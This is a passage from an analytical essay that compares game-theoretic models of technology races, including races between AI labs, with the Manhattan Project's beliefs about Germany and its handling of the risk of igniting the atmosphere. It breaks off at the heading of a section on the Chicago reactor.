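The models also differ in how much a lead helps. In the simultaneous-choice models, a wide enough lead nearly guarantees victory. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader can finish first, but its greater knowledge doesn't change the chance that the laggard's crude version will work.

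These two assumptions explain why the gap can be dangerous. The tie is fairly safe because a small cut in safety can't break it, so equal rivals don't keep undercutting each other as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the waiting model, a state can get ahead of an equal rival only by switching from the cautious version to the powerful one. Switching gives it the first turn but raises its chance of winning per attempt only from 13 to 14 per cent, while the chance of disaster rises from 1 to 11 per cent.

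The results do not seem to depend much on level 3 being perfectly safe, even though that safety gives tied states something to wait for. They were largely similar when Stafford and colleagues made level 3 as risky as the other levels.

The simultaneous-choice models therefore fit a real programme better if only the finished product is dangerous and the better team nearly always finishes first, whereas the waiting model fits better if tests or early versions are dangerous and a weaker team might finish first by luck. A historian would also need to know whether the side that was behind had a crude option to deploy. Without one, scientists who think they are losing cannot gamble in this way, though they can still cut corners in the laboratory.

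### Safer technology and more disasters

In the same model, safety research that makes the powerful version less dangerous has a direct benefit, but it can also lead states to deploy that version when they would otherwise have waited or used the cautious one. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and in this model it can outweigh the direct benefit.

Another of Stafford and colleagues' examples has an enmity of 0.3, faster learning (α = 0.25) and more effective technology (σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.05), with δ₁ at 0.05. When one state is ahead and δ₀ is 0.25, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the cautious version. The risk of disaster over the whole race is about 4 per cent. If researchers then cut δ₀ to 0.15, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have, and the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent. Further cuts do reduce the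 risk, because the states are already deploying as incautiously as they can.

A safety improvement is more likely to help when enmity is higher, because bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous versions of their weapons. In the paper's calculations, lower enmity never increases the risk. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances in weapons technology until the improvement is large, or work on making less powerful versions safer so that states choose those instead.

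It would be rash to apply this advice widely, because the increase in risk comes from states jumping between a few separate versions. A smoother choice can give a milder result. In Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, AI laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When the share spent on safety rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories race harder, and the share they spend on capability rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. In further calculations where safety research is more productive, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. These figures describe scenarios and are not forecasts.

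### Giving up and going for broke

Economists were studying laggards in patent races long before anyone applied race models to AI. In these races, firms pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent. A firm that is far behind may drop out because its small chance of winning no longer justifies the cost. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* both trace this idea to models from the 1980s by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors and by Christopher Harris and John Vickers.

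Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that even a tiny lead can be enough to keep the follower out of the race. If the follower can only overtake by first drawing level, and the leader can see it coming, the leader can always speed up in time. The follower knows this and doesn't start, so the leader can work at a comfortable pace. Competition survives if the follower can jump ahead in one step, or if the leader is slow to notice what the follower is doing. Harris and Vickers (1985) found a similar result for two firms taking turns to move towards a finishing line, where the firm in the weaker position gives up. In their 1987 model, where progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

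Dropping out makes sense in these models because research costs money. In Stafford and colleagues' main model, staying in the race costs nothing, so the laggard can wait but has no reason to leave. They conjecture, but do not prove, that if laggards could give up, corner-cutting would be worst when the weaker side is close to giving up, because extra effort matters most then.

A laggard that stays in the race may prefer a riskier method even if it is no faster on average. Suppose one round is left and the laggard is two steps behind. A safe method moves a competitor forward one step. A risky method moves it forward four steps or back two, with equal probability, so it also gains one step on average. If the leader plays safe, the laggard loses with the safe method but wins half the time with the risky one. If the laggard plays safe, the leader has the opposite incentive, because the risky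 method would turn a certain win into an even chance of losing.

Luís Cabral (2003) gave conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?*, found that patient competitors take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. They also found a condition under which both competitors take risks when neither is far ahead.

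"Risky" in these two papers means unpredictable. A failed gamble sets the gambler back, but it doesn't kill anyone or harm the rival. The side that is behind might gamble everything on an unproven design while following every safety rule. The theory predicts less safety only where the unpredictable method is also the dangerous one, as with the crude version in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### Gaps in the newest models

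Several models from 2025 and 2026 deal with the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Most of them are more about how many firms are racing, or how well firms can watch each other, than about the gap in capability between them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of catastrophe may not restrain anyone. A catastrophe would hurt every competitor no matter who caused it, so a competitor choosing between moving now and waiting expects the same harm either way, and only the fear of being second affects the choice. This argument holds only if waiting does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, waiting does reduce it, and many laggards wait for that reason.

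*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. It examines the number of firms rather than the gap between a leader and a laggard. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

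In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the distance does affect the leader's choice. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a laggard that races adds no danger until it takes the lead. Stafford and colleagues assume the opposite. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard always races and the leader may slow down to let it catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety research.

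The leader gives up its advantage by slowing down, so its willingness to do so depends on the size of the gap. In one numerical example, the leader is level with safety research and 0.1 ahead of its rival, and so earns about 35 per cent more than the rival. Racing forever is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured relative to its current profits. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival will also slow down after catching up, but only 0.340 if the rival will keep racing. The model's formulas imply that once the gap exceeds about 0.29, where the leader earns 2.4 times as much as its rival, slowing down immediately is worse for the leader than racing forever, even if the rival is certain to slow down too. In this model, a wide gap is dangerous even if the laggard does nothing reckless, because the leader has too much to lose by slowing down.

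In this model, a leader that starts level with safety research is willing to slow down however large its lead, provided the danger is great enough. If the danger is low enough, the firms can't keep to a safe pace even when they are tied.

Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* suggests the opposite. In its model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance and may strengthen it. So if one firm stops earlier, the other has no more reason to continue and may stop earlier too. A leader with a weak rival behaves more like a monopolist, which stops earliest.

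This reasoning holds only if each firm sees at once when the other stops and trusts it to act rationally. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, and learns of a stop only after a delay, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

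Gan models laboratories that start level and choose the same speed in equilibrium, so no gap appears. They race because each hopes to get ahead. In the calibrated example, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5, and a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize 55 per cent of the time. If arriving earlier did not help a laboratory win the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If the laboratories agreed on a common speed, it would be 6 per cent. The remaining difference, between 12 and 6 per cent, arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others, although the share attributed to each cause depends on which one Gan removes first.

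Gan also considers what happens if every laboratory immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, and the laboratories slow to the speed they would have agreed on. A tie is very dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a competitor can break it, but this one is safe because no competitor can. Real publication would be slower and less complete. It would also help foreign rivals, which the calculation leaves out.

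If one laboratory chooses to slow down alone and fall behind, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each laboratory would be worth without it. In Gan's main example, a small slowdown has no effect on the rivals, and a larger one makes them slow down only part of the way.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A leader worried about a laggard could offer it knowledge in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such an offer. Two states do AI research, which is costly and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady benefit. At some unknown point, one state makes a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage.

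Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing for good. If the agreement holds, the leader is sure to make the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting.

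In Stafford and Trager's main example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader would stop sharing because it is so likely to win anyway. Other parameter values allow a wider range of gaps. In general, the bargain requires that discoveries come often enough, that ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, that any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and that it matters a lot who makes the breakthrough.

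Oddly, high stakes help the bargain hold. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the bargain fails whatever the gap between the two sides. The laggard would accept it even when only one discovery behind, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to keep sharing.

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a very wide gap can prevent a race even without an agreement, because the laggard gives up as it would in a patent race. If they are worth somewhat more, the laggard keeps going however far behind it is. A leader may then share even with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting, if accidents are harmful enough.

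Paying the laggard may not work as a substitute for sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race. The leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader who breaks the agreement.

Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold despite some secrecy. A laggard that does hidden research risks exposure through an accident, and in some cases the cost and danger are enough to deter it. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share knowledge on a fixed schedule. Bad luck can end this arrangement, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. A practical agreement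 would also have to define what counts as one discovery, which the model assumes is already clear.

Stafford and Trager offer the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the weapons objected to forgoing them for nothing, and American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could build a bomb within ten years. In response, the superpowers added a promise of peaceful nuclear technology. In Stafford and Trager's reading, these countries were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers had to offer them something, but not so close that they would refuse the offer.

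The treaty fits the model only loosely. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, so nobody could beat them to it, and the treaty covered many countries at very different distances from a weapon. Historians disagree about whether countries agreed to the treaty in return for the offer of technology. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

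Sharing could also backfire in the waiting model. If a distant laggard with high enmity learns enough to make its crude version work some of the time, but not enough to catch up, it gains a good reason to deploy where it had none before. The bargain prevents this only while the laggard keeps its promise not to pursue the dangerous technology.

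## What Manhattan Project scientists said about Germany

To apply the models to the Manhattan Project, we need to know whether its scientists thought Germany was ahead or behind. In 1942, most of those who wrote down an opinion thought Germany was ahead. By mid-1944 the officials in charge thought it was behind, and by the end of that year there was little reason left to fear a German bomb.

### Letters and memoranda, 1939 to 1942

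Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, wrote the first warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939. He asked Einstein to sign it because his own name carried too little weight. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, Szilard reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He also warned that the Germans had begun research and might soon be dangerously ahead.

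The government responded slowly to the warning. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the first government grant was $6,000 for uranium oxide. By November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research.

In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote that it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was building a bomb, but also "quite possible" that nobody there had realised that separating uranium isotopes would make one possible. To find out, they suggested that the British look for unusual activity at the uranium mines under German control, check for German purchases of uranium abroad, and try to locate Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separation.

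Their case for starting work held whether or not Germany was ahead. No shelter could protect a large population from such a bomb, so the best reply to a German one would be to threaten to use another. Separating enough uranium would take at least several months, so starting once Germany had the weapon would be too late. They doubted that Britain would want to use the bomb, because the radioactivity would probably kill many civilians.

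A country that wants a bomb only as a deterrent doesn't have to finish first, as long as it finishes soon after its rival. In the race models, by contrast, the loser gets no value from its technology. Frisch and Peierls's reasoning is therefore a strong reason to start early but a weaker reason to take risks to finish a few weeks sooner.

By the summer of 1942 the Americans were much more alarmed. The table shows how their estimates changed over the next two and a half years. Houghton quotes the 1942 statements, and *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes the later ones. Harold Urey was a chemist working on isotope separation, and Henry Stimson was the secretary of war. Samuel Goudsmit was the chief scientist of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for the German programme.

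| Date | Who | Where Germany stood |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton | Ahead, with bombs possible in 1943, a year before the American ones |
| June 1942 | Urey | Ahead by about a year |
| December 1942 | Bush | Possibly ahead by six months or a year, but with almost no real information |
| January 1944 | Groves | Unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but still a possible threat |
| February 1944 | Stimson | Probably still in a race with the United States |
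| June 1944 | Stimson | Probably ahead at the beginning, in a race he now described in the past tense |
| June 1944 | Bush | Probably well behind |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit | Without a bomb and unlikely to have one in a reasonable time |

In June 1942, Compton wrote to Bush that he could not see the Americans managing to "catch up with the Germans" unless Germany had missed something or Allied attacks slowed its work. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the scientists feared a rival would "catch up", but in Compton's letter the Americans are the ones who have to do so.

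The scientists had several reasons to worry. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had found the first evidence of fission in 1938, and a German physicist, Siegfried Flügge, had published articles about its possible uses in 1939. Peter Debye, who had directed the leading physics institute in Berlin, arrived in the United States in January 1940 and said that practically every German expert on atomic physics was going in and out of his old institute. Germany had captured uranium in Belgium, laboratories with cyclotrons in Paris and Copenhagen, and Europe's only working heavy-water plant, in Norway. (A cyclotron is a machine for studying nuclear reactions, and heavy water can slow neutrons in a reactor.) Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most admired physicist, had visited the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down every job his friends offered him.

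Most of this evidence showed what Germany could do, not what it was doing. Szilard did hear that the Germans had already started a chain reaction, but only from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist.

The scientists mostly estimated the German lead from their own progress. Urey thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans were less efficient, and he gave them a year's head start. An American separation plant would take two years to build, so he concluded that the Germans would have theirs in one. In the first half of 1942, American calculations lowered the estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need and more than tripled its expected power. This progress was also alarming, because if the Americans could build a bomb, the Germans presumably could too.

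The models with private information leave out this kind of reasoning, because in them a team can't infer anything about its rival's capability from its own. Wellerstein adds that Compton had no intelligence about Germany when he wrote. He thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but points out that it also suited Compton, who wanted the American programme to go faster.

Compton also feared radioactive poisons, and in July 1942 he warned that within the next few months the Germans might drop bombs designed to spread radioactive material. Later that year some scientists expected an attack on Chicago on Christmas Day and sent their families to the country. Ord presents the American work on such poisons in 1943 as a response to fear of Germany. But Houghton writes that Compton had suggested developing radioactive weapons for American use as early as 1941, so the fear may only have revived an existing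 idea.

### What they remembered afterwards

Later recollections tend to make the German threat seem clearer than it was. In the explanation Ord quotes, Frisch said that scientists in Germany had "very probably" thought of the bomb too and started work. In 1940 he and Peierls had called German work on a bomb conceivable, but had also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had realized that a bomb could be built. This small change makes the decision to go ahead look easier. Frisch did not say in either version that Germany was ahead.

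In his 1947 remark, Einstein also didn't say whether Germany had been ahead or behind. He regretted his letter to Roosevelt because the Germans had failed to build a bomb, which implies only that he had once thought they might succeed.

Goudsmit's memory of 1942 fits the letters better. In a 1947 book, which Houghton quotes, he recalled that many of his colleagues had secretly hoped the bomb would be too difficult to build during the war. When they found it was probably feasible, he wrote, the thought of German superiority "drove them almost to panic".

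In October 1942, Hans Bethe, an émigré physicist who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and Victor Weisskopf learned that Heisenberg would be lecturing in Zurich that December. They first thought of sending someone to talk to him, but the conversation might have revealed to the Germans that the Allies were building a bomb. They then proposed kidnapping him, with Weisskopf himself going to Zurich. Oppenheimer and Bush passed the idea on to the military, who rejected it. Weisskopf later called it "harebrained". The plan shows how much they feared Heisenberg, but it doesn't show how close they thought he was to building a bomb.

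Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool in 1939, left the fullest account of how his view of Germany changed. In a passage quoted by The Independent, he recalled that his first reaction to the idea of a bomb was to put it out of his mind. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying that he started work because he had convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon, and that he never imagined the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany. Frisch and Peierls had made the same argument about deterrence.

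Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944. In a recollection quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he could see from the beginning that his reason for coming did not really justify his being there. He stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay about leaving the project, he explains that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were not going to build one first.

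Like Urey, Rotblat judged Germany by American progress, but he came to the opposite conclusion because he saw how much work a bomb took, whereas Urey saw that one was possible. Rotblat's worry about a shortcut is the closest any of these scientists came to fearing that a rival behind them would catch up. It kept him at work for most of a year, but he didn't say that it made him or anyone else less careful.

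### What Germany was doing, and what the Allies knew

Until 1942 the scientists were right to think they had a serious rival. According to Ord, the Germans had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could be used in a bomb. In April 1942, one of their experimental reactors produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans achieved this.

In June 1942, the German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had (figures from GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents). Houghton writes that they turned to reactors for powering ships, while Hitler chose to fund rockets. Heisenberg estimated in 1967 that Germany had spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war and perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets. The German programme never achieved a self-sustaining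 chain reaction.

On 17 June 1942, Bush asked Roosevelt for permission to move from research to production. The Americans therefore began their push to build a bomb in the same month that the Germans gave up theirs, just as American fear of a German lead reached its height. Wellerstein writes that the Germans thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. This mistaken belief was part of the reason they gave up.

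The Americans learned little at first because physicists were doing the intelligence work themselves. Bush hoped to find German bomb factories by looking for places with unusual supplies of electricity and cooling water. By September 1942 he admitted that this was making no progress, because the existing German grid could have supplied such a factory without a large new power station. News from scientists in occupied Europe often passed through several people and changed on the way.

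Most professional spies knew no physics, and teaching them what to look for would have increased the risk of revealing the American programme. The Army, the Navy and the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency, also had trouble cooperating. Ord still finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German programme they feared so much, especially since they went to great lengths to sabotage the heavy-water plant in Norway.

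The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the British could have settled the question by the summer of 1942, when they knew the Norwegian plant was sending its heavy water to only two addresses, in Berlin and Leipzig. This claim is too strong, because a factory for separating uranium would not have needed heavy water. The deliveries suggested only that reactor research was still on a small scale.

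By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was not a serious threat, because they could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the enormous factories that a bomb would require. They told Groves, who had taken over American atomic intelligence that September. He replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but could not accept this as final until someone had explained the reports of German uranium supplies and the early interest of German scientists.

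Some precautions against Germany continued for months. Houghton writes that some American officers carried Geiger counters on D-Day in June 1944 in case the Germans had spread radioactive material. That same month, Stimson was already describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense. In November, Alsos found strong evidence at Strasbourg that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their equipment in the spring of 1945.

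The claim about catching up applies only to the late war, because the Americans could not have feared that Germany would close the gap until they thought they were ahead. By then, the people with the best information were less worried about Germany than at any time since 1942.

### Who left and who stayed

If fear of Germany kept the scientists at work, many of them should have wanted to stop when the threat ended. Rotblat did, asking to leave Los Alamos in late 1944 and sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, writes that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the laboratory after learning that there was no longer any danger of a Nazi bomb. Marnham also names two leading physicists, Max Born and Lise Meitner, who had refused to work on the bomb. Both were refugees from Germany, so the German threat did not persuade everyone who had reason to fear it.

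Rotblat had other reasons to be unhappy. In his essay he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he admits he may not have the exact words. He also talked to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. But in emails described by The New York Review of Books in 2005, Rotblat said he made his decision because of the news from Alsos, which he heard from James Chadwick, the head of the British team. He wrote the essay and the emails more than forty years after the event, but he gives the same main reason in both.

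The official explanation at the time was different. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. A historian relying on records from the time would therefore arrive at the cover story. It may have been partly true, since his wife was in danger and died in the Holocaust. Wellerstein also notes that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, discusses other factors in his departure.

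Rotblat also wrote about why his colleagues stayed, based on conversations he had before he decided to leave and long afterwards. They most often cited curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to oppose any further use once there was peace. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Having left the project himself, Rotblat was hardly a neutral judge, and he may have been unfair to this last group.

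Some scientists who stayed after Germany's defeat later found it hard to explain why. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the danger from Germany and did not reconsider his reasons when Germany was defeated. Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's experimental physics division, had qualms but remained until the end, according to *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*. He said in a documentary that he could not understand why he had not left after Germany's defeat.

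In 1944 Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan first had a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms. Wellerstein argues that the project's purpose had shifted from deterring a German bomb to attacking a country that had no bomb, while the views of scientists like Szilard had not really changed. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the work would change if Japan were the target.

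Few scientists left the project, which shows that fear of Germany was no longer needed to keep them working in 1945. Their fear in 1942 could still have been sincere, because people can join a project for one reason and stay for another. Leaving was also harder than refusing to join, because by the end of 1944 the scientists had spent years on the problem and were close to solving it, and the war with Japan was still going on.

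### Whether they should have checked

Haydn Belfield, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks from technology, thinks the scientists should have made sure they were in a race before urging their government to run one. In his view, the United States would probably not have made such an enormous effort without them, and their mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. He sees the missile gap as a second case of experts racing against a rival that was not racing. He also advises experts to be suspicious of secrecy, which can hide evidence that a race is over, and to keep their influence over how governments use their work.

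Ord thinks racing was a reasonable way to prevent Hitler from being the only one with atomic weapons, given what the scientists knew. Germany had given its programme political support early, and it could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But he accepts that signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to take part on the information they had. The two disagree mainly about how much better that information could have been.

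Better information would not have slowed the Americans down before 1942, because Germany had a real programme. Ord thinks that knowing more about it would probably have made them hurry. For information to slow them down in June 1942, they would have had to learn of Germany's decision to cut back its programme in the month it was made. Trying to find out more was also risky. Ord thinks that if the Germans had learned how seriously the Americans were taking the bomb, they would very likely have expanded their programme instead.

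Belfield's advice is much more useful for the years after that. By the end of 1943 the British had a good answer, but Groves wanted certainty and did not act on it. Spies can't prove that there is no bomb factory, so by his standard the race could end only when the Allies occupied Germany.

Ord suggests that some scientists might have stopped work if they had heard about the German decision of 1942. The behaviour of Rotblat's colleagues in 1944 makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out. Los Alamos did not open until 1943, and a physicist who heard the news before moving there would have had much less to give up by quitting.

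## Which hazards the Manhattan Project accepted, and why

Americans most feared a German lead in 1942, so the effect of that fear on safety should be clearest in that year's decisions. The project's scientists had to decide whether to continue work on a weapon that might ignite the atmosphere, and whether to start the first nuclear reactor in the city of Chicago. Germany had surrendered ten weeks before they tested a bomb in July 1945.

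### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. The explosion would be hotter than anything people had ever produced, and air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. For the reaction to spread, this energy would have to heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse.

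Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile, Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He thought Teller "was very quickly convinced". At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, whose more detailed work, in Bethe's view, settled it well before the test.

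Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946. Nitrogen fusion could spread through the air only if it heated the air faster than the air lost heat, so the report compares the two rates. Fusion first heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to the electrons around them. The electrons radiate that energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed that they fuse whenever they touch, which exaggerates the danger. The loss was still larger than the gain at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain.

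No bomb foreseen at the time could have heated the air to anywhere near 100 billion degrees. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

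The physicists still did not call ignition impossible. Wellerstein notes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He also isn't sure that the physicists used exactly this reasoning before Trinity, although Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely" (Time), but in 1976 he wrote that it was simply impossible.

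### Compton's threshold

The novelist Pearl Buck brought Compton's remark about preferring Nazi slavery to the end of mankind to a wide public in a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article at length. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability.

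If Buck was right, this is the one case in which a leader of the project said how much risk of disaster he would accept to beat Germany. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a chance of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. The threshold also implies a value for enmity. Suppose stopping would have given Germany a safe victory and going on would certainly have prevented it. In the models, stopping is then worth 1 − η and going on is worth 1 − p, where η is enmity and p is the risk of disaster. Someone who would go on only while p is below three in a million therefore has an enmity of 0.000003. If Germany had only one chance in ten of getting a bomb, the implied enmity would be 0.00003.

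Both figures are tiny compared with the 0.9 in the earlier examples. They make sense if the disaster is the end of humanity, because even a Nazi victory would be a small loss by comparison. Competitors with so little enmity would take every precaution against it unless they were almost exactly level in capability. A model with high enmity therefore suits a smaller disaster, which a competitor might consider only slightly worse than defeat.

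### Whether Teller was still afraid in 1945

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay development so that scientists could do more calculations and tests, and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until after Trinity. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly blame uncertainty about Germany for the decision to go ahead.

Neither Bethe nor Ord mentions Teller asking for a delay. In their accounts it was Oppenheimer who took the problem to a superior, and the calculations that followed satisfied Teller in 1942. Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later and was tired of the subject. He may also have underestimated how long the danger troubled other people, since he had not believed in it "from the first minute", as he said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus. But he remembered worrying at Trinity that a part he had helped to design might fail and spoil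 the explosion.

There is some evidence of unease. Fermi offered bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, although Bethe and Wellerstein both treat this as a joke. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test, in July, had carried greater risks than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein notes that Teller was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so Teller had a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty.

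The evidence suggests that Teller accepted the calculations while knowing that they had gaps. He had largely given up his fears by the time the United States went ahead with Trinity.

The project could still have been more careful. Ord suggests that one separate group of physicists could have worked on the problem independently, and another could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. He also compares the calculation with one from 1954, when Los Alamos scientists wrongly assumed that one ingredient of a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb exploded with three times the expected force. If scientists this good could make such a mistake, the chance of an error in the ignition argument was probably much larger than three in a million.

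An outsider questioned the argument in 1946, before a series of tests in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, worried that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea, and wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk seemed "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how weak the case was.

Measuring how often nitrogen nuclei fuse would have been a better check but would have taken a long time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for this purpose only in the early 1950s, and its measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1942, waiting for such a machine might have meant giving up the bomb for the rest of the war. The physicists stopped checking because they thought they had the answer, and none of these accounts describes anyone considering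 the wait and rejecting it because of Germany.

Ord points out that a German bomb could have caused the same disaster. If Teller had been right, American restraint alone would not have removed the danger, and the Americans would have had to consider warning the enemy. Each side's own precautions are less worthwhile in the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in which either side can cause a disaster. But the American physicists don't seem to have argued for going ahead on these grounds.

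### A reactor in the middle of Chicago

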